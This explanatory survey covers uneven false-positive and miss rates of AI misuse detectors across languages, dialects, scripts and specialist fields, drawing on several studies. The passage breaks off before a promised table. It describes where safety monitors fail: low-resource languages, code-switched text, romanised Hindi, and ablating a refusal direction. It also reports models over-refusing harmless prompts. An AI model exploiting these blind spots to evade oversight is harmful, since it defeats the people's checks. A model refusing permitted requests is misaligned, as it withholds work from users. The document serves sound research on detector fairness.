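# False-positive rates of AI misuse detectors across languages, specialist fields and user groups

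## How one threshold gives different groups different false-positive rates

A misuse detector is a program that runs alongside a large language model to catch people trying to do harm with it, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon or a network break-in. The detector gives each prompt, response or conversation a score and flags any that score above a threshold. Some of what it flags is harmless, and these false positives are not spread evenly across users. With one threshold for everybody, harmless people who write in a certain language, work in a certain profession or use a certain product can be wrongly flagged several times as often as the average user, even when the false-positive rate for the whole service is very low. A group here means any set of inputs that share a language, a subject field, a product surface (such as a chat app or a programming tool) or a type of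 user.

### Detectors, and what a flag sets off

Many detectors are probes, which are small classifiers, often linear, that take the language model's internal activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its answer. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind in work on detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini. This probe multiplies each token's activations at one middle layer by a learned list of weights, averages the results over all tokens and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights so that this score is high for known attacks and low for known harmless prompts. Newer probes keep a running score. *Monitoring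 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that updates its score at every token and flags a conversation at the first token above the threshold.

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Some return a probability. Others return only a label, so the choice of which labels count as a flag acts as the threshold. The open guard model Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran its smallest version on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. In ten of the eleven languages they tested, it flagged 40–50% of these sentences when only "Unsafe" counted, and 78–85% when "Controversial" counted too.

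Companies often run detectors in sequence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false positive from the probe does not by itself block the user's answer.

A flag from the last stage affects the user, but the effect varies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a flagged virology request to Claude Opus 5.5 goes to a less capable model and the user is notified, whereas the company outright blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The checks also cover files, memory and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had been downgrading certain requests without telling users.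 A harmless user could therefore receive a worse answer without knowing why.

OpenAI may hold a response back for an additional automated check, offer a retry on a weaker model, or withhold the content. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the company may temporarily run the extra check on every request from that account. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can lose access for its whole organisation after repeated violations, according to the company's *Safety checks*.

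### Measuring the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the catch rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of misuse inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so each is hard to interpret without the other. For example, Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set, and report that the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages.

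Because misuse is rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still flag far more harmless inputs than misuse attempts. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is misuse and that a detector catches 95% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 misuse attempts and 9,999 harmless inputs, so nearly all the reviewers' work comes from false positives. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day at a false-positive rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%.

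AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random misuse input scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A calibrated score, by contrast, matches the observed frequency of misuse, so 30% of inputs with a score of 0.3 are misuse.

Developers choose a threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs kept out of training. They usually pool traffic from all users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several of their classifiers so that each one alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This procedure fixes the average rate across the collection but not the rate in each group.

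### Two groups under one threshold

The group-conditional false-positive rate is the false-positive rate among the benign inputs of one group. In symbols, for a score $S$, a threshold $t$ and a group $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = P(S > t \mid \text{benign},\, g),$$

which is the definition in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), a work on fairness in classification, applied to a score with a cut-off. If every input belongs to exactly one group, the overall rate is an average of the group rates,

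$$\mathrm{FPR} = \sum_g w_g \,\mathrm{FPR}_g,$$

where the weight $w_g$ is the group's share of benign traffic. A small group has a small weight, and its rate can climb a long way before the average moves. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. As a matter of arithmetic, that figure would allow a group with 0.1% of the benign traffic to have half its prompts refused, provided nobody else had any refused. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average could not rule it out.

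Usually the difference is less extreme, and one group's benign scores are only somewhat higher than another's. Suppose benign scores in group A are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those in group B are normally distributed with the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs in A. In B the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags about 3.4%. If B supplies 5% of the benign traffic, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3.4%, or 1.1%. A developer who wanted exactly 1% overall would raise the threshold to about 2.37, which would still flag 3.1% of benign inputs in B.

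The difference adds up for someone who uses the model every day. Over 100 independent benign prompts, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, in group A and about 97% in group B. Real prompts are not independent, because people often return to the same subjects and write in the same style. As a result, fewer people are flagged, but each of them is flagged more often. Under a rule like OpenAI's, all of their requests may then go through extra checks.

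At one threshold, the Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, 6.71% of hard benign prompts about security (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording) and 11.48% of benign multi-turn security conversations. Kramár and colleagues knowingly accepted this difference. They set the threshold using ordinary prompts and attacks, without hard benign prompts, and their overall error measure gives a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a hard benign prompt.

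Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that users in other fields could have it sooner, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A retrained classifier, announced in August 2026, cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

### Shift, spread and overlap

A group can have a high false-positive rate because its benign scores are higher, because they are more spread out, or because they overlap more with its misuse scores. A new threshold for that group can correct for a shift or a wider spread, but not for overlap.

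The distinction goes back to work on toxicity classifiers, which score online comments for abuse. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues simulated score distributions with each of these faults and examined when a single threshold could still work for every group, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The table below is a similar exercise with invented numbers. Misuse scores in group A have mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Group B's scores are A's plus 0.5, and group C's are A's multiplied by 1.3. In group D, benign scores have mean 1.5 and misuse scores mean 2.5, both with standard deviation 1.

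| Group | False-positive rate at 2.33 | Catch rate at 2.33 | Threshold for a 1% false-positive rate | Catch rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference | 1.0% | 95.3% | 2.33 | 95.3% |
| B, shifted | 3.4% | 98.5% | 2.83 | 95.3% |
| C, wider | 3.7% | 98.6% | 3.03 | 95.3% |
| D, overlapping | 20.3% | 56.7% | 3.83 | 9.2% |

In groups B and C, a higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and gives the same catch rate as in A. Only the position or scale of the scores was wrong. The ranking within each group is as good as in A, with an AUROC of 0.998.

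Borkan and colleagues found a nearly pure shift in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. On their template sentences, a random harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored below a random toxic sentence from the rest of the data only 43% of the time. Among sentences containing the word, a random harmless one scored below a random toxic one 98% of the time. The classifier could therefore tell harmless from toxic sentences with that word, but it scored them all too high. A shift can also lower a group's scores, which causes the detector to miss misuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found lower scores for harmful prompts in languages with little training data, though the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

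Group B's full recovery depends on its misuse scores having risen along with its benign scores. If only the benign scores had risen, the two distributions would be closer together, and a threshold of 2.83 would catch 88% of B's misuse instead of 95%. Overlap also matters when a group's scores are widely spread, so Borkan and colleagues treat wide spread with overlap and wide spread without it as different faults. Real groups will often show a mixture of these patterns.

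In group D the AUROC is 0.76, so no threshold works well because the detector ranks misuse above benign inputs too unreliably. A threshold that holds false positives to 1% catches only 9% of misuse, and one that catches 95% of misuse flags three quarters of all benign inputs. Fixing this requires a better score, which may mean more training data in that language or field, or a second detector. An easy test can also hide the problem. When *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced ordinary harmless prompts with hard benign ones, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic but only from 1.000 to 0.993 in French.

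When groups' scores are shifted or spread differently, the obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. Mondrian conformal prediction is a way to choose these thresholds with a statistical guarantee for every group. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a study of multilingual text classification, a pooled threshold exceeded its 90% reliability target in well-resourced languages and fell short in hard ones, while separate thresholds met the target in every language.

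Calibrating the score so that 60% of inputs scoring 0.6 are misuse in every group does not equalise false-positive rates. Suppose a homework app and a tool for security work each receive 1,000 inputs, with a perfectly calibrated score and a threshold of 0.5. In the homework app, 10 inputs score 0.6 and the rest score 0, so the detector flags 4 of the 994 benign inputs, or 0.4%. In the security tool, 100 inputs score 0.6 and the rest score 0, so it flags 40 of 940, or 4.3%. The rates differ because the security tool has more borderline traffic. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and concludes that a gap in error rates alone does not show that a group has been treated unfairly. The gap may reflect a real difference in risk, but the detector still blocks 40 harmless inputs in the security tool.

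### Why a low false-positive rate can mislead

With its own threshold, Group D has the same 1% false-positive rate as the other groups, but the detector misses 90% of the group's misuse. A report that gave only false-positive rates would not show this problem.

Sabadin and colleagues found something close to this in real systems. They tested each system on the harmless look-alike sentences and on implicit hate, meaning hateful statements with no slurs or swear words. On Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it, a system that was just a word list flagged 0.0% of the harmless sentences, compared with 52.7% in English, and missed 100% of the implicit hate. The list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so they matched nothing.

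Three guard models showed a milder form of the pattern. Each flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed more implicit hate in romanised Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, with miss rates there between 40% and 77%. The models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech, so the absolute figures probably understate how well they do their intended task. The comparison between languages is still informative, because native speakers labelling the same Hindi sentences reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.92, while the guard models' AUROC was 0.54.

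## Languages: shifted scores and weaker separation

Most of the evidence on uneven detector performance compares languages. Safety systems built mainly on English often work worse in languages with little training data, and researchers disagree about why. In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues argued that harmful prompts in these languages still score higher than harmless ones, but that their scores are lower than in English, so a new threshold can fix much of the problem. In September, Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda replied in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the scores no longer separate the two groups well once the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. If they are right, a separate threshold will not be enough for a language like Amharic.

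### Lower scores for harmful prompts

Aziz and colleagues gave harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages to three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven languages in between and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. Between the high-resource and low-resource groups, the rate fell by 57 percentage points for Qwen, 51 for Llama and 24 for Gemma.

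Some models show the opposite pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each a commercial model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. Of these, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok answered 22.0% of harmful prompts unsafely in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the prompt explained only about 2% of Grok's safe answers. A language's share of the web is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave in that language.

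A model's refusal of a harmless prompt is a kind of false positive. The rate of such refusals rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, although Aziz and colleagues describe it as low throughout. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, and without it the low-resource average is 6.5%. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts and Gemma 30.4%, compared with 0.4% and 2.0% in English. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, since GPT-4o-mini counted 146 refusals in a sample of 600 answers where human annotators counted 127. Even so, the low-resource languages had both more misses and more false positives. A simple downward shift in scores would have produced more misses but fewer false positives, so something else must also affect refusals.

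To see whether the models register harm in these languages at all, Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness score from the activations. They used a method called difference of means, which has four steps:

1. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, and record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one layer.
2. Average the activations of the harmful prompts, and separately those of the harmless prompts.
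3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1. This is the harmfulness direction.
4. Score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

In symbols, with $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ for the harmful and harmless averages and $h(x)$ for the activations of prompt $x$,

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v.$$

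Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average harmful prompt has activations (4, 3) and the average harmless one (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt then scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.3. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so it isn't flagged. If harmful prompts in Swahili typically score 2.0 and harmless ones −1.5, this threshold misses most of the harmful prompts, even though their scores are still well separated from those of the harmless ones.

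Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from the ten high-resource languages together. The direction contributes to refusals. When they removed it from the activations at the most sensitive layer, refusal of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. When they applied the same direction to the remaining languages, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations restored refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger multiple than high-resource ones.

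### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If harmful prompts in a language score lower, the threshold for that language should be lower too. Aziz and colleagues scored a small, equal number of harmful and harmless prompts in each low-resource language and picked the threshold that gave the highest F1, a measure explained below. They then tested that threshold on new prompts. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve the result. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others, with a mean F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912 in the language it was calibrated on. In Llama, it did much worse on the other languages, with a mean F1 of 0.628 compared with 0.804.

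F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that really are misuse. If a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with catch rate $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}.$$

Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 does not hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level. One threshold might catch 95% of misuse and flag 10% of harmless prompts, while a stricter one catches 80% and flags 1%. The looser threshold has an F1 of 0.93 and the stricter one 0.88, so this procedure would pick the looser. In real traffic with one misuse attempt per 10,000 inputs, the looser threshold would catch 15 more attempts per million inputs and flag about 90,000 more harmless ones. A company that needs a false-positive rate of 1% would have to choose its threshold differently. It would also need many more than the 32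 harmless prompts per language in the largest budget used for steering, because one error in 32 is already a 3% rate.

The steering experiment used the reset threshold to change the models' behaviour. A classifier that combines directions from the ten high-resource languages first labels each prompt. If the label is "harmful", the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activations, which pushes the model towards refusing; otherwise it removes the direction. With 32 examples of each kind per language, refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Refusal of harmless prompts rose more in some languages. For Qwen in Sinhala, it went from 11.6% to 25.6%, while refusal of harmful prompts went from 41.4% to 74.7%.

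Some of the remaining failures came from the model rather than the classifier. With Qwen in Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts correctly, but in 52.1% of all cases Qwen answered a harmful prompt despite its correct label. A misuse detector would avoid this problem because its score triggers the flag directly and does not have to change what the model does.

### What happens with hard benign prompts

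Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions for training chatbots. These differ from the harmful prompts in topic, wording and length. Balani and Panda built a similar set and found that length alone ranked harmful above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688. A probe could therefore score well without responding to harm itself. Aziz and colleagues also tested other harmful prompts, including ones about local Indonesian concerns that native speakers wrote or edited, and their best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90. But they kept Alpaca-style harmless prompts in those tests, so those results could also reflect differences other than harm.

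Balani and Panda replaced both halves of the test with prompts from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. Safe prompts of this sort, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, can look dangerous. On this set, prompt length distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Balani and Panda machine-translated the prompts from English into nine other languages, trained a logistic-regression probe on English activations alone, and applied it unchanged to the translations.

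The probe transferred almost perfectly on the easy prompts, much as Aziz and colleagues had found. On the hard prompts, AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B dropped by only 0.003 in English and by an average of 0.017 in Spanish, French and Mandarin. The average drop was 0.042 in Hindi, Vietnamese and Arabic, and 0.276 in three low-resource languages, Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. The drops followed the same order in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, averaging 0.251 in the low-resource languages.

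AUROC can make a serious loss look small, because a detector with a low false-positive rate flags only the highest-scoring prompts. The last column of the table converts the AUROC with hard prompts into the share of misuse that a detector would catch if each language had its own threshold, set to a 1% false-positive rate. The conversion is illustrative and assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread; Balani and Panda did not measure these shares.

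| Language | AUROC, easy prompts | AUROC, hard prompts | Implied catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 87% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 59% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% |

Under these assumptions, protection would fall considerably even in Mandarin and Hindi. In Amharic, the detector would catch barely more misuse than random flagging, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC (0.496 to 0.601) includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

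The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Balani and Panda accept that a weak signal can still support a useful threshold, particularly when the harmless prompts are easy. Their experiment also tests whether an English probe transfers, a narrower question than whether the model represents harm in Amharic. They chose the layer that worked best in English and trained no probe on Amharic, so harm in Amharic might be readable from another layer or along another direction. But poor transfer is enough to cause the problem for a company that trains its detector on English and deploys it everywhere.

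### Translation and tokenisation

Machine translation could produce the same pattern. If it garbles a carefully worded safe prompt, the result may be unsafe or meaningless. Balani and Panda checked this by translating each prompt back into English and measuring its overlap with the original using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but AUROC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across all nine languages, lower chrF was associated with larger drops, but the association was not statistically significant without Amharic, which had by far the worst translations.

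This is good evidence that translation isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it plays no part, because a prompt can keep its meaning when translated back and still read unnaturally in the target language. Zhang and colleagues, using different prompts and models, found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in particular languages. They also found a few severe mistranslations behind some of the most extreme cases.

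Tokenisation is another possible explanation for the drops in AUROC. A tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) built mostly on English and other common languages breaks words in rarer scripts into many small pieces. Information about harm may then be spread too thinly to reach the last token, where the probe reads it. For each English word in the original prompts, Qwen used 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops in both models, although the correlation was significant only in Aya. Hindi was an exception, because Qwen used 5.34 tokens per word, slightly more than in Amharic, but AUROC dropped by only 0.069.

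Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations. After Balani and Panda accounted for translation quality, low-resource languages still had significantly larger drops. Once they also accounted for tokens per word, neither resource level nor tokens per word was a significant predictor. Tokenisers tend to split words in low-resource languages into the most pieces, so a clear answer would need more languages like Hindi, where resource level and tokens per word don't follow this pattern, or an experiment that changes only the tokeniser.

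### Guard models on look-alike hate speech

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used sentences in eleven languages to test five open systems: a word list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences, which largely removes the concern about translation. The harmless sentences included replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, negated hateful statements and ordinary swearing. The harmful ones were implicit hate. For three systems, the table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate missed.

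| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% / 42.1% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| French | 41.9% / 54.3% | 30.3% / 12.1% | 63.0% / 5.0% |
| Portuguese | 57.8% / 24.6% | 25.6% / 12.3% | 63.6% / 3.6% |
| Arabic | 43.9% / 51.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7% / 18.6% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

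These rates are far higher than the same systems would produce on ordinary traffic, because every harmless sentence is meant to resemble a harmful one and the guard models were used for a task they weren't designed for.

The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with the same threshold of 0.5 in both. French speakers therefore got fewer false positives but less protection, and Portuguese speakers got more of both. Separate thresholds could even this out, but the classifier would still be poor at distinguishing toxic sentences from harmless ones, because its AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

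The larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged harmless sentences at similar rates in all eleven languages, with differences no larger than chance would produce. But it missed between 9% and 24% of implicit hate in nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. Greater size mainly helped in the nine languages where the smallest version already performed better. Average AUROC in those nine rose from 0.65 with the smallest version to 0.81 with the larger one, while in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

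PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless sentences in Arabic, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of implicit hate, a rate exceeded only in romanised Hindi. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless Arabic sentences but miss even more hate. PolyGuard's training data covered both Arabic and Hindi, so a detector can perform badly even in a language it supports.

These figures have other limitations. Hate speech is partly a matter of judgement, and French annotators labelled 55% of the "harmless" look-alikes as hateful. The sentences come from templates, and none of the eleven languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Yoruba. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops a rival approach to detecting harm, although they tested only open systems on public data.

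### Pooled figures and guards for agents

Tests of guard models that cover many languages often report one rate for all of them combined. *ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BabelSafe, a benchmark with prompts generated directly in each language from the text of local AI laws and policies. Its 13 language settings include Arabic, Korean, Turkish and both European and Canadian French. On the simplest prompts across all 13 settings, PolyGuard flagged 22% of safe inputs and caught 67% of unsafe ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each prompt, flagged 27% and caught 94%.

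The pooled rates changed sharply on harder prompts, where safe requests mention prohibited conduct and unsafe ones are disguised in professional language. PolyGuard's false-positive rate fell to 2% and its catch rate to 21%. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged almost no safe prompts and caught 4% of unsafe ones. Much of this is due to mismatched definitions. In BabelSafe, a prompt is unsafe if it breaks a particular legal or policy rule, but most guard models learned more general categories of harm.

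Zhao and colleagues report an F1 for each language for their own guard model, BabelGuard-7B. On the harder prompts, it ranges only from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese. But F1 combines missed unsafe prompts and false positives into one score, so two languages with the same F1 could have very different false-positive rates. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, an F1 of 0.90 could mean a catch rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 19%, which are the model's pooled figures, or a catch rate of 82% and no false positives. The benchmark also covers none of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied.

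The direction of the error can depend on the guard model as well as the language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) examines models that monitor AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. When the instructions were translated, open guard models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while those that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Long instructions with several numbered tasks caused most of the errors, and the effect was largest in a low-resource language. Testing only in English would not have revealed either the overblocking or the underblocking.

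Translating inputs into English before they reach the guard model might catch some harm that it would otherwise miss. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a guard model flagged 17.9% of a set of Swahili answers to unsafe prompts after machine translation into English, having passed all of them in Swahili. Some of those flags may come from translation errors, and the figure does not show how often harmless Swahili text would be flagged after translation. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* lists translation and per-language thresholds as candidate remedies for over-blocking but tests neither.

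### Dialect, mixed language and script

False-positive rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. The best-known example is African American English, though the main findings come from classifiers older than today's guard models. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year with five different datasets. The bias came partly from the labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. It is unclear whether current misuse detectors have the same bias, but the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of harmless English sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about their own group.

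Many people also mix languages in a single message, which linguists call code-switching. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Safety Probes* that their probes performed near chance on code-switched requests to four open models. When they retrained the harmfulness probe on ten languages, the average AUROC fell by 0.006. Training on more languages separately may therefore do little for text that mixes them.

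Script can matter as much as language. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the word list and all three guard models failed on Romanised Hindi. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the implicit hate in it, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless sentences. Its AUROC of 0.64 was still its highest in any of the eleven languages, so writing Hindi in Latin letters does not make every system fail.

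### Retraining on local data

Where harmful and harmless scores overlap, the detector needs more training on the language as people use it. For *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) further trained Llama Guard 3, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters, on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts from a local chatbot and PTT, a popular online forum. People checked and labelled the borderline cases. To add examples near the boundary, the team used another language model to turn harmless prompts into harmful variants, and kept those that human annotators judged unsafe.

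The original model flagged 14 of 532 harmless held-out prompts, a false-positive rate of 2.6%, and caught 75 of 133 harmful ones (56.4%). The retrained model flagged 1 harmless prompt (0.2%) and caught 125 harmful ones (94.0%). Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both kinds of error. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking independently of the threshold, rose from 0.654 to 0.970.

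The older models' errors also show what local knowledge involves. About 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed used a joking format from Taiwanese internet culture that disguises an insult as an innocent question. Others contained Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters, which are hard for a model trained on standard Mandarin to recognise. Qwen3Guard's weakness was flagging too much. With "Controversial" counted as a flag, it flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Qwen3Guard was trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, so a lack of Mandarin data was unlikely to be the problem. People in Taiwan discuss such subjects casually, and a detector that applies a different standard of political sensitivity will flag these discussions more often.

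The test probably overstates how well the retrained model performs. Its prompts come from the same collection as the training data, and automatic tools had given the harmless ones low toxicity scores, which makes them closer to Alpaca's everyday instructions than to XSTest's look-alikes. The test also had only 532 harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.2% represents a single error. Still, Chu and colleagues found that a much smaller training set of 1,078 prompts, half of them harmful, gave a catch rate of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Many communities could manage to label that many prompts, although a model that already handles Mandarin fairly well may need less local data than one with almost no ability in Amharic.

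## Medicine, security and other specialist fields

Many professionals write prompts that resemble misuse. An emergency doctor may ask how much of a drug is fatal, and a penetration tester, who breaks into a client's network with permission, asks many of the same questions as a criminal. Detectors often give such prompts high scores because their training has led them to associate certain topics, words and forms of request with harm. A higher threshold for medicine or security can reduce false positives, but the detector may then miss most of the misuse in that field. Better training data helps more, though no detector that reads only the text can distinguish a professional from a malicious user who sends the same prompt.

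### Alarming words and forms of request

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to distinguish malicious from ordinary prompts in public datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short word sequences were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. A probe could therefore pass this kind of test by learning vocabulary alone.

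That does not prove the probes worked this way, so Wang and colleagues tested it more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased some of them so they no longer had the form of the original instructions. In the six combinations of model and dataset that the team retested, the false-positive rate fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The form of a request was apparently enough to set off the probes, so they might also flag a technician's question, which is often just a short request for a procedure.

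In a third experiment, the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless but alarmingly worded prompts from XSTest. The main probes in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) flagged at most 1.2% of the same prompts. They used a different layer, method of combining tokens and rule for setting the threshold. Sensitivity to single words therefore depends heavily on how developers build the probe.

Probes can also learn features specific to one dataset. When Wang and colleagues tested their probes on malicious prompts from collections absent from training, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of them. They also flagged 5–21% of the ordinary prompts in a set absent from training. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a similar weakness in 15 open models. They reworded harmful and harmless requests, then compared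 a classifier based on word frequencies with Latent Guard, a published probe that reads activations at the end of the user's instruction. In every model, the word-frequency classifier was better at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. Other probes at the same position did about as well as classifiers that used general-purpose numerical summaries of the text. For these prompts, the activations added little to what a simple text classifier could learn.

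### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz tested what happens when topic can't be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. He had language models write pairs of requests with the same topic and similar framing but different actions. The difference is like that between analysing malware during an authorised investigation and adapting it for an attack. He reviewed every pair by hand, and his main test set has 70 pairs.

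The probes used a difference of means, the same method used to derive the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues tested across languages. Schwarz trained one probe for each of five open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. He set each threshold so that about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests scored above it, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the pairs. The last column of the table converts AUROC into a catch rate under the same assumptions as the language comparison.

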